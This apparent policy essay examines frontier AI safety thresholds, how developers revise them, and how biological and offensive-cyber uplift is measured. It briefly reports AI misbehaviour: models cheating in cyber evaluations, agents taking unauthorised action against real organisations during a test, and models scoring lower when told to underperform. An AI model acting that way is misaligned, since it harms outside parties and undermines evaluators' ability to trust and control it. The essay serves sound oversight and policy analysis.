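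The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gives letter grades for a wider range of safety practices. In its December 2025 edition, which covered eight companies, Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest overall grade, a C+. The reviewers credited Meta with basing its thresholds on outcomes but thought it had set its trigger for safeguards too high. They noted that xAI had numerical thresholds but had not explained how crossing one would lead to action.

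Both assessments came before the 2026 revisions, so the scores for Anthropic and Google DeepMind no longer describe their current policies. The scores also mainly reflect what companies wrote or disclosed. A company with a vague policy may still act cautiously, as Anthropic did when it restricted Mythos even though its policy had no cyber threshold. But outsiders could not have predicted that decision from the policy or held Anthropic to it, and a legal trigger has to make both possible.

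### Companies that move their own lines

The main criticism of voluntary thresholds is that companies can rewrite the thresholds they have to obey. For example, on 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protecting model weights against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under that standard.

Anthropic reasoned that the danger at CBRN-3 came from large numbers of people getting unguarded access, which was more likely to happen if someone found a general way past the model's refusals than if an employee stole the weights. The argument is plausible, and few employees could have carried out such a theft. But an outside reviewer would have wanted to hear it well before the standard was about to apply.

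In a smaller case from 2024, Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval between tests to six months. It explained that frequent deadlines led to rushed tests that might miss what a model could do. This reason is also sensible, and Anthropic disclosed the lapse itself.

The February 2026 revision mattered much more. Anthropic had previously promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It now says it can't promise to follow its recommendations for the industry if its competitors don't. It argues that if one careful company stopped while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* judged that honesty about these limits was better than keeping commitments that Anthropic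 wouldn't follow in practice, but warned that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

OpenAI's policy moved in a similar direction when it dropped its medium-risk limit. Fortune reported that the 2025 version would let OpenAI consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. But the framework requires OpenAI to confirm that the rival lacks comparable safeguards, find that relaxing its own would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

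If each company sets its protections slightly above those of the least careful rival, standards can fall across the industry even if every company keeps its commitments. As a check, Anthropic requires both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, to approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on comparisons with rivals. Neither is independent of the company in the way a regulator is.

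Some revisions have made policies stricter. Google DeepMind added its tracked level and raised its recommended security for models with dangerous misuse capabilities, including new measures against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. Flynn and colleagues attribute the company's 2025 revision to lessons from using earlier versions and to changing practice elsewhere. Anthropic gave its trust the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report. Nobody knew in 2023 which tests would still be informative in 2026, so a company that never revised its thresholds would now be using poor ones.

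A regulator could let companies revise their thresholds while limiting the conflict of interest. It could require a company to give notice of any weaker threshold, explain the change, and apply the old threshold to models already in training or testing. Under that rule, Anthropic could still have changed its security standard in May 2025, but Claude Opus 4 would have had to meet the earlier version.

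## Measuring biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear uplift

A company that keeps its thresholds fixed still has to find out whether a model has crossed them. For biological weapons, testers have to use safe substitutes, which become slower and more expensive the more closely they resemble real laboratory work.

| Method | What testers do | What a strong result shows | What it leaves open |
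|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge benchmark | Ask the model fixed questions | The model knows relevant facts | Whether the user lacked those facts or could apply them |
| Troubleshooting test | Ask why an experiment went wrong | The model can give advice that few experts could | Whether a beginner would ask the question and act on the answer |
| Agent task | Give the model software tools and a long piece of computer work | The model can do some steps alone | All the physical steps |
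| Expert red-teaming | Have specialists seek dangerous help and rate it | Where the model would help a skilled person | How well the same person would do without it |
| Written-plan trial | Compare plans made with and without the model | The model improves plans | Whether the plans would work |
| Laboratory trial | Compare people doing safe laboratory work with and without the model | The model improves practical results on those tasks | Other tasks, other people and newer models |

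SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* also ranks theoretical arguments lowest and trials with people highest. SecureBio is a nonprofit that writes some of the tests developers use, so it has an interest in defending them. But it is right that tests of the model alone are useful, because a developer can repeat them on every new version.

### Knowledge and troubleshooting tests

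Knowledge benchmarks are most useful when a model scores poorly. A model that can't answer basic questions is unlikely to guide anyone through advanced work, provided that testers have tried hard to get its best performance. A high score is much weaker evidence that a model can give such guidance. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), recent models answered about 85% of 400 questions from the WMDP test correctly, and about 69% when OpenAI told them to underperform.

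Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, examined such tests for the research organisation Epoch AI soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. They found that developers often describe their benchmarks publicly, but models quickly reach the top of the scale, and it is unclear what this means for real risk. They also found that the existing evaluations don't fully answer the strongest sceptics. Someone who believes that hands-on skill is the bottleneck has no reason to change their mind because of a written test, however hard.

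According to the forum post *AI and biological risk*, Epoch AI considers the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) much more informative than WMDP because it targets the tacit knowledge that laboratory work with viruses requires. The VCT has 322 questions about experiments, some with images. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the model must select all the true ones and no false ones. Thirty-six virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's indicative threshold is 31%, roughly the 80th percentile of expert scores. Astra scored 55.8%.

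Models refuse some of these questions, so testers have to decide how to count refusals. Astra's score is 55.8% if refusals count as wrong and 63.1% if they count as right. The choice matters more in OpenAI's 60-question test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, where the same two methods give 63.3% and 90.0%, on either side of the 80% threshold. Astra refused 16 questions and would have needed to answer ten of them correctly to reach the threshold. Counting refusals as right is cautious, but it doesn't measure what the model knows. Testers can learn more from a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse.

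### Agent tasks and expert red-teaming

Agent tasks test whether a model can carry out a long piece of work, not only answer questions about it. For OpenAI, SecureBio asked a helpful-only version of Astra to rebuild six biological AI models from the papers describing them. Astra's versions reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports scores of 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology design tasks. Both are just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable.

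Software usually grades such tasks, and its scores may not match what would work in a laboratory. Anthropic intends to drop one genetic design test because the grader can reject sound designs and pass ones that would not work. OpenAI is retiring a protein test partly because some versions of its model inferred from a label in the test files that each question had only one right answer.

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and judge how useful it is. Anthropic's experts rated Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two of the three chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third rated it 0.

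These sessions can uncover faults that fixed tests don't cover. Reviewers found estimates that were wrong by a factor of ten and figures that were guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried them into later work. But the ratings don't measure uplift directly, because each expert has to imagine how the work would have gone without the model.

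### Trials with written plans

A human uplift trial replaces that guess by comparing people who have the model with people who don't. In early 2024, OpenAI randomly assigned 50 experts and 50 students to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. According to the training company AI CERTs, GPT-4 raised average accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. About 10% of the students' chats triggered refusals, which may have reduced their gain.

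RAND's 2024 study had 12 teams spend 80 hours each on attack plans. EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons*, a research summary, reports no statistically significant difference in viability between plans made with AI and those made with the internet alone. With only 12 teams, the study could have detected only a very large difference. Both studies used models that are now about three years old, so their results are weak evidence about current ones.

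Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports a larger effect. Participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and graders marked the plans against a list of requirements. The average score was about 63% with the model and 25% with the internet alone, a ratio of 2.5.

Anthropic had set its threshold for significant risk at a ratio of 5. *AI and biological risk* reports Epoch AI's objection that it was unclear where this figure came from. The control group scored 25%, so reaching the threshold would have required a score of 125%, which even a model that produced perfect plans could not achieve. Anthropic did not rely on the ratio alone when it decided to apply stronger protections.

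Newer exercises use stronger models but have no control group. In the Mythos 5.1 exercise, five teams had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Each team included a biologist with a doctorate and a specialist in using language models. The two teams that included experts in plant disease scored slightly higher than the other three, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model.

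Anthropic repeated the approach with Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from the new system card. Graders estimated that people without the model would need 15 working days, or 120 hours at eight hours a day, to reproduce the reports that the teams wrote in 16 hours. The estimate for an earlier model, Opus 5.5, was 8.4 days. Yet no report from any of these exercises has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

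These figures suggest that current models save skilled people a lot of time on research and planning, but the figures are opinions about what would have happened without the model. A few teams working with only the internet would have provided a direct comparison.

### Novices at the computer and in the laboratory

Two studies from February 2026 compared novices with and without access to language models and reached very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used questions and coding tasks done at a computer. Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The study describes this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, where the odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.4.

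On the VCT, novices with a model scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for those without one. The novices with a model also scored higher than virologists who had taken the test earlier, who averaged 22.1%, though the conditions were not identical.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether novices with a model would also do better at practical work. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour laboratory sessions. They worked alone on five tasks that modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they made was harmless and is used in gene therapy. Staff taught them safety but not technique.

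The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off, and 76 to use only the internet. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before the assignment, and those who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include all three developers, helped fund the study but had no authority over its design.

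The main measure was whether people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with the models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) succeeded. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The other results were more favourable to the models. For growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with the models and 55.3% without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The group with the models also succeeded about six days earlier on average. Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with the models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A combined analysis of all five tasks estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had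 finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main measure, but its result fits a modest benefit better than none.

### What a trial of 153 people can miss

A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%, while limiting the chance of a false alarm to 5%. For a comparison of two success rates, a standard approximation gives the sample they need:

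People in each group = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

p₁ is the success rate without the model, and p₂ is the rate with it. The factor 7.84 reflects the chosen power and false-alarm rate. For a rise from 5% to 10%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) ÷ 0.0025, or about 430 people in each group. The model doubles the success rate in every row below, but the required group size still depends heavily on the success rate without it.

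| Success without the model | Success with the model | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | About 80 |
| 10% | 20% | About 200 |
| 5% | 10% | About 430 |
| 1% | 2% | About 2,300 |

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, close to the first row, so about 75 people in each group seemed enough. Subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% without the models and 27% with them. The tasks turned out to be much harder than expected. With 76 people in each group, a true rise from 5% to 10% would mean about four successes in one group and eight in the other, and a conventional test would detect it only about one time in five. Hong and colleagues calculated that their own test, which could detect only improvement, had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

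The trial still rules out some effects. Calculated from the published counts as a difference in percentage points rather than a ratio, the 95% interval runs from about −10 to +7. The models of mid-2025 therefore probably did not enable an extra 10% of these novices to complete the sequence, which is roughly the increase in Righetti's proposed threshold. (Righetti is one of the trial's senior authors.) But the models could have doubled a low success rate without the trial detecting it. A developer can therefore cite the finding of "no significant difference" as evidence that uplift was not very large, but not as proof that there was none.

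A trial with 430 people in each group and the same schedule would take about 134,000 hours of participants' time. Researchers can learn more from a small trial without recruiting more people by counting the steps each participant completes, because this also uses information from those who don't finish. They could also choose tasks that more beginners can complete, though those would be worse stand-ins for the steps that stop real attackers.

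### Why the two kinds of result differ

Novices taking a written test can often copy the model's answer and get credit for it. In a laboratory they have to notice what is going wrong, describe it to the model, judge the reply and carry out its instructions by hand. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners often lack the knowledge to do this well. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

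Poor use of the models may also have contributed. Forty percent of the people with access never uploaded an image, although a photograph of cells that were growing poorly might have produced better advice. However, people who used the models more didn't do significantly better at growing cells, so more practice with chatbots might not have helped much.

The models' errors caused some failures. The models gave clear instructions for growing cells but often made mistakes when participants asked which DNA fragments and materials to use for the assembly task. Participants with model access submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the other group, but they requested the right materials no more often.

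Differences in scoring also explain part of the gap. People earn credit for every right answer on a written test, but on the main laboratory measure, a person who completed two tasks out of three earned none. On the step-by-step measure, the laboratory results are closer to the written ones, though the benefit is still much smaller.

The trial also complicates the dispute over tacit knowledge. Growing cells requires sterile technique and the ability to recognise healthy cells, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. More than half the novices grew cells with only the internet to help them, far more than the researchers had expected. This suggests that some tacit skills are easier to learn alone than sceptics believe, and that part of the danger exists without AI.

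### From 2025 models to 2026 models

The trial began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and participants gained access to two newer ones before it ended. All of these are now well behind the best models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate for frontier models.

Test scores have risen since then, but they don't show how much more models now help novices in the laboratory. In 2025, o3 had already scored 43.8% on the VCT, about twice the average for virologists, yet novices with access to it gained little in the laboratory. Astra has since scored 55.8%, but if excellent written advice helped novices little in 2025, slightly better advice might not help them much more now.

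The stronger reason to expect more uplift is that some of the obstacles in 2025 were model errors. A newer model that chooses the right DNA fragments would remove one of them, even if its user were no more skilful. Better image analysis, or a model that asks for a photograph unprompted, could remove another. These changes would not improve the user's manual skill, so the 2025 result is better evidence about physical technique than about tasks where participants failed because the model was wrong.

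No laboratory trial of similar size using late-2026 models appears to be public. The closest evidence involving beginners is Reflection AI's planning exercise with Beam, but it lasted only five hours and Beam is not among the strongest models.

Laboratory trials are too slow to decide every release. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published it the following February. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argues that policymakers should promote realistic experiments with clear controls and avoid mandating assessments that lack scientific rigour. A workable compromise is to use quick tests to decide whether a developer owes a safety case, and run a large laboratory trial perhaps once a year to find out what their scores mean in practice. Until the trial's results are available, a developer whose model scores high on a troubleshooting test would owe a safety case, in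 which it could argue that the score overstates the danger.

### How developers turn results into a rating

OpenAI used four tests to decide whether Astra had reached its High threshold in biology and chemistry.

| Test | Experts compared | Threshold | Astra, refusals wrong | Astra, refusals right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 36 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Faults in published laboratory methods | 19 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
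| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Not stated | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Faults in unpublished laboratory methods | 12 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four thresholds if refusals count as right answers, so OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. The company suspects two of the three tests Astra passed have become too easy to distinguish between models, and may retire them. It also says further laboratory studies could change the conclusion. The rating therefore means that OpenAI can't rule out meaningful help to novices, but it isn't an estimate of how large that help is.

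For the Critical threshold, OpenAI used four other tests, in which the model predicts the results of real experiments on proteins and viruses. Three of them use unpublished data. Astra did not reach any of the four indicative thresholds, so OpenAI concluded that it was not Critical. OpenAI calls these thresholds preliminary and set them with help from outside experts, 14 of whom answered a survey about the three new tests. Nobody has shown that a model becomes dangerous at the score experts estimate would be impressive.

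Anthropic relied more on judgement, treating Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1, its level for known weapons, because the model was generally more capable than earlier ones it had already treated that way. It also said it may spend less effort on deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold once the matching safeguards are in place. This is a sensible use of staff time, but it means the public learns less about uplift as models become more capable.

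The harder decision concerned CB-2, the level for novel weapons. In one automated test of predicting how genetic sequences would behave, Mythos 5.1 outscored at least 90% of the 57 skilled human participants. Anthropic still decided that the model fell short of CB-2. Its reviewers had found few original ideas, poor strategic judgement, unreliable summaries of published findings and badly calibrated estimates. In June, Anthropic had called the same decision about Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for earlier models, and said that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

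Anthropic and OpenAI can draw different conclusions from similar results. Both use a test from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, in which a model predicts whether altered versions of a harmless virus will assemble properly. Anthropic considers a result notable if its model, using only its own knowledge, beats a simple use of a specialised public protein model, and Mythos 5.1 did. OpenAI gives its model 5,000 examples to learn from and sets the threshold at 0.600, more than twice the specialised model's 0.288. Astra scored 0.528, below that threshold. The two companies' scores are not directly comparable because the set-ups differ, but Astra's result would have counted as notable if OpenAI, like Anthropic, had only required its model to beat the specialised one.

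*Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the Mythos 5.1 decision, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2 but objects that the decision may rest on fewer than ten experts. It also says Anthropic may have given the model too little computing time in the genetic sequence test, since the human participants had an estimated two to ten times the resources. Its most serious criticism is that Anthropic disclosed no independent check of its biological and chemical findings, although outsiders had tested the model for other risks. OpenAI did publish results from SecureBio, which measured a VCT score of 57.8% for Astra, excluding the questions the model refused.

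Mowshowitz also accepted the decision that Mythos 5.2 fell short of CB-2, but wanted to know what result would have changed it. This uncertainty is the main weakness of Anthropic's approach as a legal trigger. Expert judgement can account for faults that a test misses, but a regulator can't enforce a threshold that no result would clearly cross. OpenAI's method is easier to check, but its thresholds have little connection to measured uplift. Developers could keep using expert judgement and still commit in advance to results that would change the rating, such as a feasibility score of 6 out of 10 or a team of generalists that consistently matches specialists.

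### Chemical, radiological and nuclear evidence

There is much less public evidence on chemical uplift. OpenAI relies on its biological tests for both ratings, and Anthropic's evidence on Mythos 5.1 includes the views of only three chemists. No public trial appears to have compared novices doing chemical work with and without a model. Researchers could use harmless substances in such a trial, as Hong and colleagues did with a harmless virus. They might have to withhold some results, because a list of the steps beginners found hardest would show an attacker where to seek help.

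The main obstacle to making a radiological weapon is getting the material, which a laboratory trial would not test. Testers could compare written plans, but few results from such comparisons are public. The Mythos 5.1 system card has no section on radiological or nuclear weapons, which is consistent with Anthropic's decision to remove both from its thresholds.

Secrecy limits testing of AI models for nuclear uplift even more. US law treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even if that person has never worked for the government. A developer therefore couldn't publish a realistic test, and even a list of which model answers were correct would reveal secret information.

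Since 2024, Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. NNSA specialists examined Claude models for nuclear and radiological risks. They gave the company general findings and guidance but no secret details, and Anthropic doesn't publish the results.

The best-known product of this work is a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into worrying and harmless ones. The NNSA supplied indicators of dangerous requests, and Anthropic used them to build a classifier it could run on its own systems. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifier was 96% accurate in preliminary tests. That figure measures how well the classifier sorts conversations, not how much Claude would help a weapons programme.

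The partnership shows that a government can help a company protect its model without handing over secrets, although the public can check little of the work. For a nuclear trigger, a government laboratory could similarly test the model and tell the developer only whether it had crossed a secret threshold. The developer would know that it had to make a safety case without knowing exactly why, so officials with security clearance would have to examine part of the argument themselves. An independent reviewer with the same clearance could check that the laboratory applied its threshold consistently to every company.

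## Measuring offensive cyber capability

Cyber tests can come much closer to the dangerous task than biological ones, because testers can let a model attack real software on a sealed machine but can't let it help make a real biological weapon. Cyber tests also often produce results within hours. Their main weaknesses are that a sealed machine usually has nobody defending it, and that the tests become too easy for new models almost as fast as evaluators can write harder ones.

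### From puzzles to real software

The main kinds of test appear below, from the cheapest and least realistic to the most expensive and realistic. An exploit is a program or set of commands that uses a flaw to make software do something it shouldn't.

| Test | What the model has to do | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag puzzle | Break into a small prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag" | Real products, and operations with many stages |
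| Reproducing a known flaw | Trigger a flaw after reading a description of it | Finding the flaw, and gaining anything from it |
| Building an exploit | Turn a known flaw into control of the program | Finding the flaw, and often the other protections around the program |
| Cyber range | Take over a simulated company network, often from a foothold inside it | Usually live defenders, any penalty for setting off alarms, and the first break-in |
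| Search for unknown flaws | Find and exploit flaws in current products that the makers don't know about | Choosing a victim, staying hidden and profiting from the attack |

Two tests of the same kind can give very different scores. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, while Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports 42.4% on ExploitGym. In both tests, the model receives a known flaw and has to build an exploit. But ExploitBench has only 41 flaws, all in one browser component, and gives credit for partial progress over five attempts, while ExploitGym has 869 challenges in three kinds of software and gives no partial credit. A law that set its trigger at "50% on exploit building" would apply to Astra under one test but not the other, so it would have to name the test and the scoring rule.

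### Defenders, stealth and the choice of target

In spring 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was using two cyber ranges. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes one as a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours, and the other as a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Neither had active defenders, and AISI did not penalize models for setting off alarms. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* therefore concluded from the model's success only that it could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access. AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

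The consultancy Booz Allen tested models on a defended network and scored them using traffic records, security logs and intrusion sensors rather than the models' own accounts. It gave the models no supporting software, and only Claude Mythos gained full control of the network, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. As the title indicates, the ranking no longer held once inexpensive software was added. A developer that tests its model without such software may therefore underestimate what an attacker could do with it.

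Stealth is the skill that has improved least in the published tests. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a security company that tested the model with OpenAI, reports an average success rate of 52% on tasks that involve avoiding detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks that involve finding and exploiting flaws, the average rose from 85% to 100%. A developer could argue in its safety case that weak stealth limits the model's use in attacks, but only in attacks on victims who monitor their networks.

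Nearly all these tests also give the model its target, whereas a criminal can try thousands of organisations and exploit the weak ones. Suppose a model can break into 1% of organisations. A test on ten typical networks would have about a 90% chance of recording no successes, but a criminal who used the model against 10,000 organisations would expect 100 victims. Failure against a few well-defended targets, such as a particular bank or power company, is therefore good evidence about attacks on those targets but poor evidence about cybercrime in general.

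### A trial with people

The tests above measure what a model can do by itself. To find out how much models help human attackers, AISI commissioned a randomised trial from RAND. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports that 157 people, half of them using AI models, attempted three chains of cyber tasks between September 2025 and January 2026. The models made no statistically significant difference to most completion rates. Almost everyone failed the harder chains, with or without the models.

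On the easiest chain, novices with a model did 18 percentage points better than novices without one, while people with technical backgrounds gained 5 points. Most of the novices' gain came on the first questions in a chain. Aguirre and colleagues think the models gave beginners enough skill or motivation to keep going. If so, the larger real-world effect might be on how many people attempt attacks.

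The result is weak evidence about current models. Half the participants with access to a model encountered refusals, so the trial measured models with some of their safeguards working. The trial also included no model newer than GPT-5, and participants had to combine a model's advice with their own work. Three months after the trial ended, Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step attack without human help. When a model can carry out a whole attack, a novice's chance of success depends much less on their own ability.

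### How the tests filled up

Cybench is a set of capture-the-flag puzzles, the hardest of which took teams of human experts nearly 25 hours. AI World traces the progress of Anthropic's models on it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, solved about 17% of the puzzles, and Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of them when given 30 attempts at each. By then Anthropic had stopped considering Cybench a useful measure of progress. In April 2026, Mythos Preview solved every puzzle on the first attempt.

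AISI has tried to extend its scale by measuring time. It estimates how long an expert would need for each task, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had exceeded both trends.

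AISI couldn't say by how much, because even the hardest tasks in its suite were too easy to measure the models' limits. The suite has six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five every time, even though AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Without the limit, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a time.

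Limiting computing power in this way makes models easier to compare but understates what each can do. On the two ranges, performance rose with the computing power AISI allowed, and the researchers saw no plateau. A developer arguing that its model is too weak to be dangerous should therefore test it with at least as much computing power as a serious attacker could afford.

The ranges remained difficult for models only a little longer than the puzzles did. In April, Mythos Preview completed the corporate range in 3 of 10 attempts and failed to complete the industrial one. In May, a newer version completed the corporate range in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial range in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed the corporate range in 3 of its attempts, although *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports only 2.

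AISI was then planning harder ranges, including some with active defences. On 1 December 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, its response to the latest results. Two models had solved the hardest range AISI has built, which had no deliberately planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* adds that one model got in on every run, and that the NCSC now considers risk assessments from 2025 or earlier probably out of date. These results somewhat weaken the case for AISI's caution in April about better-protected systems, but success on one hardened range doesn't establish how a model would fare against a skilled security team.

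Developers have also been replacing tests. For Astra, OpenAI retired its own capture-the-flag set and a benchmark of known flaws. It also suspected that Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench was inflated, because the model might have learned about the flaws in training. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different past flaw and used that instead. OpenAI built a second version of the benchmark from 20 serious flaws that became public only after the model's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unreported flaws during the test.

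Stronger models also make cyber tests harder to trust and more dangerous to run. In July, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It later disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine test. In October, it described how it had tightened security. A law that requires cyber tests would need to set standards for containing them, because a model may first do harm during a test.

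### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the model's 244-page system card was the first Anthropic had published for a model it was not selling. Anthropic grouped the organisations that received the model for defensive work under the name Project Glasswing.

The benchmarks supported the decision, but most were too easy to show how far ahead the model was. *Claude Mythos Preview Analysis* lists a score of 0.83 on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws, and an 84% success rate at building exploits for Firefox. The more important evidence came from real products. *Section 3*, a summary of the system card's cyber chapter, reports that the model found unknown flaws in open-source and closed-source software and built working exploits for them with little human direction. AI World mentions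 reports of thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

AISI published the main outside check of Mythos Preview. The model succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level puzzles; before April 2025, no model could solve any of them. On the corporate range, it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. These results confirmed a large improvement, but AISI's published tests used prepared systems and did not check Anthropic's findings in real products. The makers of those products could check the findings, since they received the reports and had to write the fixes.

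Some commentators thought Anthropic had exaggerated its claims about Claude Mythos, because GPT-5.5 seemed about as good and OpenAI had released it. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported AISI's finding that the two had reached a similar level. Epoch AI traces much of the disagreement to there being two versions of Mythos Preview. Early tests used an internal version that was close to GPT-5.5, while Glasswing members received a much stronger one. Models were also scoring near the maximum on many of the benchmarks, which hid the difference. A safety case should therefore identify the exact version tested, and the developer should repeat the tests if it trains the model further.

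The restriction on general access did not last long. In June Anthropic released a newer, more capable model in two forms, according to their system card. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, with safeguards that blocked high-risk work in cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted, went only to a few trusted partners, beginning with Glasswing members.

Competition limited the defenders' head start in any case. AISI found that the best open-weight model it tested in mid-2026 matched closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months the previous year. If the gap stayed the same, open-weight models as capable as the April version of Mythos Preview would arrive between August and November 2026. A safety case for a staged release should estimate how many repairs defenders can make, and how many users will install them, before comparable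 open-weight models arrive.

### GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI warned that Astra might have reached the Critical level, based on internal tests and expert assessments. It slowed the model's development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary. OpenAI restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. It rated Astra Critical on 1 September and released the model on 3 September.

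OpenAI's experts produced the most direct evidence for the rating. They gave Astra a goal, the source code of a widely used product and some standard research tools, but were not allowed to offer it any ideas. Astra took 29 hours to build a working attack on a browser. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra took less than 12 hours to gain full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

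The other tests compare Astra with OpenAI's previous leading model.

| Test | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing programs without their source code, best of four attempts | OpenAI | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Breaking software similar to parts of OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Attacking current products, with no planted flaws | Irregular | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
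| Long attack scenarios, average success | Irregular | 27% | 59% |
| Avoiding detection, average success | Irregular | 51% | 52% |

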